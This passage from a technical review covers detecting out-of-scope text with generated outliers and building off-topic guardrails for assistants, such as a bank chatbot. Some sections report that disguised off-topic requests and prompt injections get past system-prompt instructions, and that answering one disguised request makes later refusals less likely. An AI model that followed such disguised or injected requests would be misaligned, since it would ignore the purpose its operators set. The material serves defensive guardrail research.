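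*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found more room for improvement in longer conversations. On 116 pairs in which one version lacked a necessary function, GPT-5.4 made the right decision 79.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, was right 76.3% of the time, so model size seems to explain little of the remaining difficulty.

Removing a tool creates a labeling problem that intent classifiers do not have, because an agent may be able to reach the same result with the remaining tools. If the bank removed a tool for closing a savings account, the agent might still be able to empty the account with a transfer, which could be all the customer wanted. *Asking Earns Nothing* therefore replays the agent's actions to check whether they achieved the intended result in another way.

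For the same reason, checking a generated request against each tool separately is not enough. In *AgentAbstain*, a second language model from a different family looks for evidence that the agent could complete the supposedly impossible task. A program also runs the possible version of the task to confirm that it works. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. The bank could likewise ask a second model to look for any way of serving each outlier request, and discard the request if the model finds one.

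## Do outliers written for one expected kind of novelty help with others?

They help with some other kinds. In the main experiment on this question, a detector trained on generated offensive statements and mathematics problems also caught programming problems, although none of its outliers involved code. But a detector trained on the offensive statements alone accepted at least 41% of the mathematics problems.

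Abbas and colleagues at IBM Research had a language model write a separate outlier set for each kind of novelty in their tests. They describe the method as "eliminating the dependency on any external OOD data source" (OOD means out-of-distribution). Developers can use it without collecting any novel texts, but they still have to know what kind of text to ask for.

### One outlier set per test

Two of the in-scope datasets come from content moderation. Civil Comments contains comments on news articles, each with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The classifier learned to label comments scored 0 as acceptable and those scored above 0.6 as toxic. BeaverTails contains prompts paired with responses, and each pair is labeled as safe or with categories of harm. The classifier learned to distinguish safe pairs from those in one harm category.

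Each classifier faced four kinds of novelty:

| In-scope text | Far novelties | Near-scope novelties |
|---|---|---|
| News comments | Mathematics (GSM8K), code (MBPP) | Film reviews (SST-2), statements about minority groups (ToxiGen) |
| Safe responses and one kind of harm | Mathematics (GSM8K), code (MBPP) | Two sets of responses from other harm categories |

GSM8K contains school math word problems, and MBPP contains simple Python exercises. SST-2 is a version of the film reviews used in the 2018 experiments. The first set of other harms covers sexual content, drugs and weapons, and the second covers discrimination and hate speech.

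Llama 3 70B, an open language model, wrote the outliers in two stages for far text and one stage for near-scope text. For the bank, the two-stage process might start with a few sample weather questions and then use them as examples for writing thousands more.

Abbas and colleagues made each detector by fine-tuning Llama 2 13B to give one of three outputs: positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" is the reject class and does not describe tone. They trained most detectors on about 6,000 texts, with similar numbers in each class. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them.

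For each test, they also trained a comparison detector on about the same number of real outliers as generated ones, taken from the same dataset as the test novelties. They call this the ideal model because developers would rarely have such data. They also tested four scores that need no outliers: confidence, energy, ReAct and DICE. The last two adjust a network's internal signals and weights, respectively, before computing a score.

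### Far text and other kinds of harm

When news comments were in scope and the threshold kept 95% of them, the detectors trained on generated outliers accepted none of the mathematics or code, 10.2% of the film reviews and 12.7% of the ToxiGen statements. The four scores that didn't use outliers accepted between 61.9% and 92.3% of the film reviews.

The results for BeaverTails were much more uneven. The table gives the share of novelties accepted at the same kind of threshold, with the best of the four scores in the first column of results:

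| Novelties | No outliers | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 24.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Code | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

On mathematics, generated outliers did slightly better than real ones, but 0.2% is only three of the 1,319 test problems. Real outliers were clearly better for other kinds of harm. For sexual content, drugs and weapons, the detector trained on generated outliers accepted two and a half times as many novelties as the one trained on real outliers. Its AUROC was 84.6% on this set, against 94.5% with real outliers, and 74.4% against 86.4% on discrimination and hate speech.

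Generated outliers still helped in both cases, because the scores without outliers missed nearly everything. Discrimination and hate speech would have been hard to detect with any outliers. Even a detector trained on real examples missed half of these texts, perhaps because texts in different harm categories often have the same tone and form.

Training on near-scope outliers also made the classifier worse at its original task. Without outliers, it labeled 83.5% of in-scope texts correctly. These are the figures after training:

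| Outliers modeled on | Generated outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 82.0% | 81.4% |
| Code | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 68.9% | 73.5% |
| Discrimination and hate speech | 79.8% | 78.5% |

Abbas and colleagues say that accuracy in the third row deviates "slightly more" from the baselines, which understates a drop of almost 15 points. They attribute the drop to the similarity between the in-scope texts and the novelties. The results with real outliers support this, because accuracy still fell by 10 points. Errors in the generated texts may explain some of the remaining 5 points. Adding a third class can't be the main problem, since the mathematics and code outliers lowered accuracy by about 2 points or less.

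For a moderation system, such a drop in accuracy could matter more than catching the novelties. Of every 1,000 in-scope texts, the classifier trained on these generated outliers misclassifies about 146 more than the original classifier does. The novelties would have to be fairly common, or especially harmful, to justify the extra errors.

Some of the misses may not matter in practice, however. If the detector misses a response about weapons but the classifier labels it as harmful, a moderation system can still block it, even though it counts as a miss in the test. But when a bank's assistant misses a novel request, any known class it assigns leads to an action the customer did not ask for.

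### What the prompts already specify

The appendix shows that each prompt describes the kind of text in its test set. The outliers for the GSM8K test are mathematics problems, those for SST-2 are film reviews, and those for the harm tests come from prompts describing the relevant categories of harmful content. Llama 3 did not copy the test texts, but the prompts specified what kind of text to imitate.

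The results therefore show that a language model can imitate a known kind of novelty, sometimes well enough to replace real examples. These tests do not measure the detection of unknown kinds, which is harder. Abbas and colleagues go further and write that generated samples can teach "a general decision boundary" that works on potentially unfamiliar text, but in the main comparison, each detector had trained on outliers written for its own test.

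Suppose the bank trains one detector on generated weather questions and another on generated mortgage questions, then tests each on real questions about the same subject. Good results would show that the bank can prepare for both subjects, but they wouldn't show whether either detector would flag a request for help with a tax return.

The comparison with the four scores is also uneven, because those scores used no information about the novelties. A detector trained on outliers written without a description of the test, or on general web text, would have been a more informative baseline. The main comparison includes neither, so it can't separate the benefit of training on outliers from the benefit of knowing which ones to write.

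The test in which GPT-4o-mini wrote scientific papers had the same limitation, because Xu and colleagues gave the model the names of the unseen classes. This objection can be overstated, since knowing the names made little difference in the CoNAL experiments, but there the missing classes were of the same general kind as the known ones. Names may matter more when the novel text is of a different kind. A model asked for text that might appear among news comments could easily produce sarcasm, advertisements and film reviews but no Python exercises.

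### Testing on kinds the outliers did not imitate

Abbas and colleagues ran one test of transfer. They used news comments as the in-scope text throughout and trained detectors on three outlier sets: texts modeled on ToxiGen alone, on ToxiGen and mathematics, and on ToxiGen, mathematics and code. They tested every detector on all three kinds of novelty, separately and together, and repeated the experiment with real outliers.

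The published chart labels the gap between the two versions. The table shows how many percentage points more novelties a detector accepted with generated outliers than with real ones:

| Outliers modeled on | ToxiGen | Mathematics | Code | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | +7.9 | +41.0 | +5.8 | +23.4 |
| ToxiGen and mathematics | +8.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +3.8 |
| ToxiGen, mathematics and code | +7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +2.4 |

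These figures are differences, so they give only a minimum for the share of novelties accepted. The detector trained only on generated ToxiGen-style statements must have accepted at least 41% of the mathematics problems, because the detector with real outliers can't have accepted fewer than 0%.

This failure is striking because mathematics problems look nothing like news comments. When the outlier set included mathematics, detectors caught all of these problems in the main test. Training on difficult near-scope outliers evidently does not guarantee that a detector will reject obviously foreign text. Near-scope training questions helped with ordinary novelties in the previous section, though, so the effect seems to depend on the outliers and the task.

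Adding mathematics solved the problem for both mathematics and code. The second detector accepted no MBPP exercises, although it had never trained on code. This is the paper's best evidence that generated outliers can help with kinds of novelty their prompts did not describe.

It is less clear how far the result extends. Mathematics problems and programming exercises both give the reader a task to solve, which news comments rarely do. A detector that learned to flag exercises would catch both but still accept a recipe or a poem. For the bank, a comparable success would be a detector trained on questions about the weather that also caught questions about traffic.

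All three outlier sets included ToxiGen-style statements, so the experiment did not test whether mathematics and code alone would help with ToxiGen. It also did not include film reviews or other harm categories. Adding the far outliers hardly changed the gap on ToxiGen, which went from 7.9 points to 8.8 and then 7.1. This suggests they did little to make the generated near-scope statements better substitutes for real ones.

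The combined gap shrank with each addition to the outlier set, from 23.4 points to 3.8 and then 2.4, and Abbas and colleagues conclude that greater diversity steadily improves generalization. But nearly all the improvement came from the first addition, which supplied mathematics to a detector that was failing on mathematics, so much of it came from covering a known weakness. The results for code show the effect of diversity more clearly, because the gap there closed before the outlier set included any code.

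The results also cast some doubt on one explanation for why generated outliers work. Abbas and colleagues plotted a sentence encoder's representations of the texts in two dimensions and found that generated outliers form broader clusters than real ones. They think this may lead the detector to draw a wider boundary around in-scope text. But if that were generally true, generated ToxiGen-style statements should have been at least as good as real ones at helping the detector catch mathematics, and they were far worse. Two-dimensional plots also lose a lot of information, and these show the encoder's representations, not the detector's.

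The detector may have failed because it learned features particular to Llama's imitations. Most of ToxiGen was also written by a language model, the older GPT-3, while people wrote the news comments. A detector could therefore do reasonably well on the ToxiGen test by recognizing machine-written statements, which would not help it with mathematics problems written by people. The experiment does not test this explanation, and a detector trained on real ToxiGen statements could use a similar shortcut.

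### The generator and the type of detector

Abbas and colleagues replaced Llama 3 70B with the 8-billion-parameter version, with news comments still as the in-scope data, and the smaller model wrote the outliers almost as well. They also compared the reject class with a separate yes-or-no detector. To make the detector, they fine-tuned a copy of the trained classifier to recognize novelties, and they kept the original to predict the known classes.

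| Detector and generator | Mathematics accepted | Film reviews accepted | In-scope accuracy in the film-review test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject class, 70B generator | 0.0% | 10.2% | 90.0% |
| Reject class, 8B generator | 0.0% | 13.6% | 90.1% |
| Separate detector, 70B generator | 0.0% | 8.1% | 92.0% |

When trained on outliers from the smaller generator, the detector missed only a few more film reviews. The choice of generator also mattered little in the experiments on scientific papers. But both models can easily write a recognizable film review, and the results might differ if they had to write bank transfer requests that break one particular rule.

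The separate detector did slightly better on film reviews, but Abbas and colleagues consider the designs similar overall and credit the generated data for most of the gains. Image experiments led to a similar conclusion about training losses. Abbas and colleagues' detector started as a copy of a classifier built on a large pretrained network, unlike the separate yes-or-no network that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on images. It already had useful features, which may be why training it separately did not hurt its performance.

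The in-scope accuracy of 92.0% is that of the original classifier alone. It does not account for the valid texts that the separate detector would reject first, which make up 5% of valid texts at the threshold used in these tests. This design must also run two large networks on each text.

Detector size mattered more on near-scope text. Abbas and colleagues tried four detectors with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally more accurate with both real and generated outliers. When the novel text was mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter detector reached 94.85% accuracy with generated outliers and 95.13% with real ones. The two smallest detectors did better with generated mathematics problems than with real ones. On ToxiGen, generated outliers did worse than real ones at every detector size, by at least 1.9 points.

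### Does rejecting these texts prevent mistakes?

Detecting a novel text is useful only if the classifier would have handled it badly. ToxiGen might resemble the Yelp reviews in the first section, since a toxicity classifier could reasonably be expected to judge its statements too.

Abbas and colleagues examined this with *selective classification*, in which a system drops the texts with the lowest confidence and classifies the rest. They mixed news comments with ToxiGen statements and ranked all the texts by each of several scores. The same ordinary classifier, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 network, then labeled the remaining texts, so only the choice of texts to drop differed.

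| Score used to drop texts | Novelties removed when dropping 20% of texts | When dropping 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 20% | 40% |
| Confidence and energy | 23–28% | 43–48% |
| DICE | 34% | 59% |
| Reject class trained on generated outliers | 60% | 88% |

Dropping texts by confidence or energy was barely better than dropping them at random. The reject class removed far more of the ToxiGen statements, and the classifier's error rate on the remaining texts was much lower. This suggests that the classifier was less reliable on ToxiGen than on news comments, and that the detector was not just discarding correct answers. The outliers were again written for this test, so the experiment shows the value of catching expected novelties but not unexpected ones.

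### When developers already know the weak spot

The objection about prompts is weaker when developers know in advance where their system fails. Abbas and colleagues give an example in their ninth test, which adds a binary head to a frozen reward model called Starling-RM-7B-alpha.

RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of responses in which one is better than the other. Starling scored the better response higher in 98.0% of the chat pairs but only 58.0% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would be right half the time. A language model trained on Starling's scores for mathematics or code would often be rewarded for the worse response.

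Abbas and colleagues therefore trained the head to treat chat as in-scope and reasoning as novel. The model could then attach a warning to a score, and developers could ignore scores that had one. The head classified 94.8% of the test texts correctly when trained with generated outliers and 95.2% when trained with real ones.

In this case, developers would know to describe mathematics and code in the prompt, because the benchmark had already exposed the weakness. Similarly, if the bank's staff knew that customers often asked about mortgages, the bank could generate mortgage questions without waiting to collect real ones. However, the BeaverTails results suggest that it should check the effect on valid requests before release.

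The remaining errors may come partly from how the test defines scope. Some of its chat texts are from MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks that also includes mathematics and coding. A detector that flagged a mathematics or coding text from this set would be wrong by the test's labels but might be right about the subject. The head detects a category in which the reward model often fails, but it can't identify which individual scores are wrong, so a warning on every reasoning text would also discard the 58% of comparisons that Starling got right.

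## Can generated outliers train a guardrail before a system has users?

Generated outliers can give a new assistant a filter for plainly off-topic requests on its first day, but it is much less certain how well such a filter handles real customers. The best published scores, around 99%, come from tests that a language model also wrote. In *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a detector tested on real requests caught only about half of the off-topic ones.

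Suppose the bank replaces its four-class classifier with a general language model. Its developers write a *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before every conversation: "You help customers with balances, transfers, lost cards and PIN changes. Decline anything else." An *off-topic guardrail* is a small classifier that reads each request first and blocks those outside this purpose. The bank needs the guardrail at launch, when there are no customer requests to train it on.

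Instructing an assistant to decline off-topic questions is often not enough. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave language models the system prompts of 21 assistants, then asked exam questions unrelated to the assistants' jobs. They also had a language model disguise each question as a request the assistant might expect. Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7% of the plain questions but 4.2% of the disguised ones, and for GPT-5 the figures were 98.4% and 63.4%. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more than 95% of both kinds, so a bank that can afford a very strong model may not need a guardrail as much.

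The bank could also try a simpler remedy first, by adding a reminder after each request to focus on the system prompt. When Lei and colleagues did this, Llama refused 98.4% of the plain questions and 85.4% of the disguised ones, and still accepted 98.3% of valid requests. But the same reminder cut the share of valid requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted from 96.7% to 56.6%.

### One detector for many assistants

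Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) supports many assistants with different purposes. According to GovTech's *Overview of Guardrails*, a language model blocks too many valid requests when asked to judge their relevance, and commercial topic filters need a list or examples of off-topic subjects.

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, therefore trained detectors that read the system prompt S and the user's request U together. The output F(S, U) is 1 if the request is irrelevant to the prompt and 0 if it is relevant. They built the training data as follows:

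1. They described the problem in words, including what counts as off-topic and which borderline cases might come up.
2. GPT-4o wrote a system prompt, some requests that fit it and some that did not, all in one response.
3. They repeated this with different text lengths, random seed words and different real system prompts as examples, so that the results would vary.

This produced more than 2 million pairs, each with a system prompt and a request. For the bank's system prompt, GPT-4o might write "I've forgotten my PIN" as a valid request and "Fix this Python error" as an outlier.

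Reading both texts lets one detector serve many assistants, because the ratio it has to learn now depends on the system prompt:

p(U | off-topic, S) / p(U | on-topic, S).

For "Will it rain tomorrow?", this ratio is high with the bank's system prompt and low with a weather service's. Adapting the detector to a new assistant takes only a new system prompt, without new outliers or retraining. The detector could also flag requests on subjects absent from its training outliers if it has learned to compare requests with system prompts, but training doesn't guarantee this. If GPT-4o often uses Python questions as outliers and seldom as valid requests, the network can learn to flag Python questions regardless of the system prompt.

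Chua and colleagues trained two small networks. The *cross-encoder*, based on RoBERTa, joins the system prompt and the request into one text, so it can compare their words at every layer. The *bi-encoder*, with 33 million parameters, processes the prompt and the request separately and then compares the results.

System prompts can run to several pages, so length limits matter. The model card for the cross-encoder, GovTech's *Off-Topic Classification Model*, gives a limit of 514 tokens (words or pieces of words) for both texts together. The bi-encoder processed up to 1,024 tokens in the experiments, and the network it is based on supports 8,192. If the bank's prompt first mentions PIN changes on page three, the cross-encoder may not process that part and may block valid requests.

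### Near-perfect scores on generated requests

The main test used 17,201 pairs that GPT-4o had written and that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted to judge relevance | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| Similarity between request and system prompt | 97% | 42% | 89% |
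| Cross-encoder before this training | 53% | 93% | 73% |

The small gap in precision between the trained cross-encoder and GPT-4o mini matters in use. If half the test requests were off-topic, the cross-encoder wrongly flagged about 1% of valid requests and GPT-4o mini about 5%. At those rates, if 20 of the bank's first 1,000 requests were off-topic, the cross-encoder would block about 10 valid requests and GPT-4o mini about 50.

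Both trained networks are fast enough to check every request. On an NVIDIA T4, an inexpensive graphics card, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair and the cross-encoder took 0.031.

The scores stayed high when other language models wrote the test. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder had 97% precision and 94% recall, so it doesn't seem to depend much on GPT-4o's phrasing. But these requests were still generated by a language model, and they may be easier to classify than those people send.

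Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, measured this difference for guardrails that enforce a company's own rules. They trained small models only on generated examples and tested them on two sets, one that people had curated and one that a language model had written and a person had checked. The table gives accuracy on each:

| Rule | Trained GPT-4.1 nano, curated / generated | Untrained GPT-5 mini, curated / generated |
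|---|---|---|
| Respond correctly to repeated messages | 96% / 93% | 94% / 90% |
| Keep employees' locations private | 87% / 98% | 87% / 98% |
| Follow the instructions for a research plan | 93% / 98% | 92% / 93% |
| Comply with health regulations | 89% / 99% | 73% / 94% |

On three of the four rules, the trained guardrail scored 5 to 11 points higher on the generated test. GPT-5 mini's scores usually differed in the same direction even though it had no training on this data, so the generated cases were probably just easier. A guardrail's developers can't discover this by generating more cases.

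### Harmful requests as a test of unfamiliar subjects

Chua and colleagues also claim that their detectors work on other kinds of misuse, such as harmful requests and *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety rules. They reasoned that such requests are off-topic for any ordinary business assistant, so they paired them with random system prompts from their own data. Across four collections of these requests, the cross-encoder caught 68% to 83% and the bi-encoder caught 82% to 99%.

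These results show that the detectors often recognize subjects that GPT-4o probably seldom wrote about. The main test was a poor guide to which network to use, because the cross-encoder did better on it but missed more harmful requests in every collection.

False alarms are harder to judge. Three of the collections contain only harmful requests, so no false alarms can occur on them. The fourth, JailbreakBench, also has harmless requests, and the bi-encoder's AUROC on it was 92%. But if the harmless requests also came with random system prompts, they were off-topic too, and an ideal off-topic detector would have flagged them. A high AUROC would then mean that the detector was responding to harmful wording instead of irrelevance to the system prompt.

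### Making generated requests harder to recognize

Fence addresses a different weakness, that generated requests may not read like real ones. Lakara and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase used it to build an off-topic guardrail for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They started with a written definition of the allowed topics and 250 harmless requests from real users. In this form, Fence therefore needs at least a pilot phase with real users.

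The procedure repeats four steps:

1. A language model called the *generator* writes off-topic requests, either from scratch or by altering real ones.
2. A second model, the *discriminator*, receives one real request and one generated one. It decides which is which and explains why.
3. The program summarizes the explanations into features that gave generated requests away and features that made them seem real.
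4. A third model, the *optimizer*, rewrites the generator's prompt to avoid the first group of features and encourage the second.

In the first round, the bank's generator might write "Could you kindly suggest a traditional lasagna recipe?" If the discriminator flagged "could you kindly" as a phrase customers seldom use, the generator might write "lasagna recipe pls" in a later round.

Fence needs this loop because its valid training requests are real and all its outliers are generated, so the detector could learn to recognize a language model's writing instead of the topic. Chua and colleagues' data does not have this problem, because GPT-4o wrote both classes. But none of the valid requests in training came from real users, so an unusual but valid message could raise a false alarm.

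The discriminator must judge style and ignore content. Lakara and colleagues first let the optimizer also improve the discriminator's prompt, but in their example the optimizer rewrote it after one round as instructions for a "content safety expert" looking for harmful text. This made the generated requests easy to identify, because they all broke the rules. However, a generator can fool such a discriminator only by writing acceptable requests, which would then be mislabeled as outliers. The researchers therefore kept the discriminator's prompt fixed.

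They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on the 250 real requests and 250 generated outliers. The test contained 154 valid and 46 off-topic requests, all real and labeled by people. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The last two columns are not in the paper but follow approximately from the other figures:

| Detector | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Off-topic requests caught | Valid requests flagged |
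|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained with Fence | 0.66 | 76% | 22 of 46 | 24 of 154 |
| Gemma, outliers from one unimproved prompt | 0.45 | 73% | 2 of 46 | 11 of 154 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 0.45 | 72% | 2 of 46 | 12 of 154 |
| Gemma, untrained | 0.44 | 77% | 0 of 46 | 0 of 154 |

Outliers from the generator's original prompt were almost useless, and rewriting the prompt made a large difference. The resulting detector still missed about half of the off-topic requests and flagged about one valid request in six. If 2% of requests were off-topic, it would reject about 150 valid requests per 1,000 to catch about 10 off-topic ones. Its accuracy was also slightly lower than that of the untrained model, which apparently never flagged anything.

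The share caught is also uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, because there were only 46 off-topic requests. GPT-5.2 did surprisingly poorly, perhaps because another language model wrote its prompt and nobody refined it by hand. This result is weak evidence that small trained detectors beat large models in general.

Fence worked much better against *prompt injections*, requests that try to override an assistant's instructions. Its macro F1 on these was 0.92, compared with 0.86 for outliers from the unimproved prompt. Prompt injections often have a recognizable form, whereas an off-topic question can look exactly like an ordinary one.

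The GovTech detectors scored 99% on generated test data and Fence scored 0.66 on real data, so these results don't show which design is better. A fair comparison would run both on the same real requests. A bank with no users can only use the GovTech design. Once it has a few hundred real requests, it could test that detector on them and then try Fence for the failures it finds.

### Ambiguous requests and changes of topic

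Both methods label every training request as either valid or off-topic, and neither deliberately includes requests that could be read either way. "What's a good savings rate?" might be a question about the customer's account or a request for financial advice. In the GovTech data, the label depends on GPT-4o's interpretation of the system prompt, which may differ from what the developers meant. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that broad system prompts make relevance harder to judge, and their detectors also did slightly worse on short texts. They suggest using the detector's probability so that an assistant could show a warning on an uncertain request instead of blocking it.

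A detector that reads one request at a time can't follow a conversation. "And the second one?" is valid after a list of accounts but meaningless alone. The detector can also miss a conversation that drifts off-topic by small steps. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant that has just confirmed a trip to Miami. Asking it to recommend a book is an abrupt change of topic, while asking about the best beaches near Miami is a subtle one.

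They used GPT-4 Turbo to write 1,080 conversations in nine subject areas, along with off-topic messages to insert in them. They then trained a language model with 43 billion parameters to refuse those messages. The test conversations were about banking, which was not in the training data:

| Who wrote the off-topic messages | Off-topic messages refused | Share of refusals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
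| GPT-4 Turbo | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Two dialogue experts | 74.7% | 96.1% |

The experts' 100 messages were harder partly because they broke different rules. Two-thirds of the generated messages were about a subject outside the assistant's purpose, compared with one-third of the experts' messages. The experts more often raised a forbidden subject or tried to change the assistant's tone. Nearly all the models tested also made more mistakes in longer conversations.

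Once an assistant answers one off-topic request, it can become more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues first gave an assistant for staff questions a disguised off-topic request that it was likely to answer. Llama 3.3 then refused 53.0% of plain off-topic questions, down from 99.6%. A separate guardrail that reads only the latest request would avoid this effect, but it would still misjudge messages that depend on earlier ones. NVIDIA has released a guardrail, trained on generated conversations, that reads the system prompt and the whole conversation. The bank could use a faster single-request detector for first messages and NVIDIA's guardrail for later ones.

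### Evidence from use

Chua and colleagues report that GovTech has used the off-topic guardrail internally since September 2024, but they give no figures for misses or false alarms in use. GovTech included the guardrail in its *Sentinel* service, which it described as a closed beta unsuitable for production systems, and planned a full version for 2025. The government's developer portal lists Sentinel as a proof of concept.

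A guardrail from IBM has also reached a product, but no results from its use have been published. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *Backprompting*, trained it to detect health advice in language models' answers. They had a model write a question for each text in an existing collection and then answer it, and they trained the guardrail on the answers. Generated data suits this task better than it suits checking customer requests, because this guardrail checks text that a language model wrote.

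The most detailed evidence concerns harmful requests. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor repeatedly retrained a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail from April to June 2026. To find unfamiliar subjects in live traffic, part of the system measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples and groups the most distant ones. When a group reaches 30 conversations, people decide whether it represents a new kind of harm.

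Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. If the new subject is gambling, for example, all the harmless examples are also about gambling, so the guardrail can't simply block the topic. Before training, it caught 42.6% of harmful gambling requests in real traffic and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. Afterward, it caught 98.9% and wrongly flagged 1.5%.

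Three earlier rounds of training on other threats had raised the F1 score on gambling only from 52% to 60%. The score rose to 99% when the outliers covered gambling itself. Generated data was thus very effective once real traffic had shown what to generate. The system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language that the generators wrote poorly.

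If the bank searches its own logs in this way, it should include requests that the guardrail accepted, because reviewing only blocked requests would reveal false alarms but not the requests that the guardrail wrongly accepted.

The guardrail's threshold would also need resetting after launch, because developers can only guess beforehand what share of requests will be out of scope. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this problem on CLINC150 with a system that acts only when its confidence is high enough. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of traffic, precision under the old settings fell to 75%. Correcting for the new mix restored precision to 94%, but the system then acted on fewer than half of all requests.

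A change in what counts as a valid request is harder to notice. If the bank starts offering mortgages, customers may ask the same mortgage questions as before, but the guardrail should now let them through. Monitoring the wording of requests can't reveal this change. A detector trained with Fence would need a new topic definition and new training data. With the GovTech design, the developers could add mortgages to the system prompt and use a few real questions to check whether the detector follows the change.

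## How can one tell whether training on outliers has helped?

Training on outliers has helped if the detector catches more unfamiliar text than an otherwise identical detector trained without them, and handles valid requests just as well. Choosing the test examples is difficult. If the novel test examples resemble the training outliers, a good result only shows that the detector learned what it was trained on. If a language model wrote all the outliers, the detector may have learned to recognize machine writing.

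The bank could run the comparison like this:

1. Keep some kinds of novelty out of both the outlier set and the generator's prompts.
2. Collect test requests written by people, and sort the novelties into near-scope and far.
3. Train the classifier without outliers, with the new outliers, and with the same number of ordinary questions from a public website. The third version shows whether these particular outliers were worth the effort.
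4. Set each detector's threshold using only in-scope requests, at the same false alarm rate.
5. Report the share caught and the AUROC for each kind of novelty, along with false alarms and accuracy on in-scope requests.
6. Have the model that wrote the outliers reword some in-scope requests, and count how many the detector then flags.
7. Compare the results with methods that need no outliers.

### Keeping whole kinds of novelty for the test

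The test should include subjects that were left out of training entirely. If the bank has 500 mortgage questions and trains on 400 of them, the other 100 measure how well the detector recognizes mortgage questions. To estimate how it would handle a subject nobody thought of, the bank has to keep every mortgage question out of training. It also has to keep the subject out of the generator's prompts, because a request for questions about "home loans" would produce the same kind of text. In the transfer test by Abbas and colleagues, a detector accepted many mathematics problems when its training outliers included none.

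The bank can get more use out of a small collection by rotating which kind of novelty it holds out for testing. With five kinds, it can train five detectors, each on four kinds, and test each one on the kind left out. It can then train the final detector on all five. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) uses a similar separation for a classifier trained mostly on generated text. It divides the source material into four parts before generating anything, and each text draws only on material from its own part.

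People should write the novel examples in the test set, since the novel text a detector meets in use will also come from people. The guardrail that Sreedhar and colleagues trained on conversations generated by a language model did much worse on off-topic messages written by people than on generated ones.

### Separate scores for near-scope and far novelties

A single average can rise while detection of near-scope novelties gets worse. Suppose the bank tests two detectors on 200 novelties, most of them far:

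| Novelties | Caught without outliers | Caught with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 160 far | 112 (70%) | 156 (98%) |
| 40 near-scope | 24 (60%) | 14 (35%) |
| All 200 | 136 (68%) | 170 (85%) |

The detector trained with outliers has a clearly better average, but it could still catch fewer novelties in use. Customers who contact a bank mostly ask about banking, so 200 real novelties might include 160 near-scope ones and 40 far ones. At the same rates, the detector trained without outliers would catch 124 of them, and the one trained with outliers would catch only 95.

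*Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), by Zhang and colleagues, argues for scoring out-of-scope requests in the same domain as the known intents separately from those in other domains. It introduces two datasets for testing the first kind. In its banking test, RoBERTa's recall was 97.0% on requests from other domains but 78.4% on requests for banking intents that had been removed from the known set. If nine in ten of the out-of-scope requests had come from other domains, the average recall would have been 95.1%, which would have almost hidden the lower recall on banking requests.

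Some benchmarks still combine the two kinds of novelty. In the Banking77 test used by *DROID*, with a quarter of the intents known, 2,320 novelties are requests for removed banking intents and 1,200 are general out-of-scope requests from CLINC150. The published table gives only one score for both groups, so a detector with a recall of 67% could have caught all the general requests but only half of the banking ones.

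Tests should also report results for new classes and new sources separately. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a classifier's confidence detected new news topics better than a language model's score did, but was worse at detecting reviews from a new source. An average over both would mainly reflect how many of each the test contained.

### Comparing detectors at the same false alarm rate

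Suppose the bank keeps 400 in-scope requests out of training and can tolerate a false alarm rate of 5%. For each detector, the bank sorts these requests by confidence and places the threshold just above the 20th lowest. This requires no novelties, whereas a threshold tuned on known novelties may fit later ones badly. Zhang and colleagues tuned theirs on development data that included out-of-scope requests, so their recall figures may be somewhat optimistic.

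The bank should then count false alarms on a second set of in-scope requests. Because the threshold was set using only 400 requests, the true rate could easily be 3% or 7%. The second set should also include slang, spelling mistakes and long explanations, because a detector can meet its target on typical requests and still reject most unusual ones.

Comparing recall at different false alarm rates can be misleading. In the comparison by Rodrigues and Vas, Claude Haiku 4.5 had much higher out-of-scope recall than RoBERTa (85.6% against 58.1%). But their F1 scores, 85.0% and 73.0%, imply that about 84% of Claude's flags were correct, compared with 98% of RoBERTa's. That means about 160 false alarms for Claude and 10 for RoBERTa on the 4,500 in-scope test requests. RoBERTa would catch more novelties if it were also allowed 160 false alarms, so some of the gap in recall comes from how readily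 each system flags requests.

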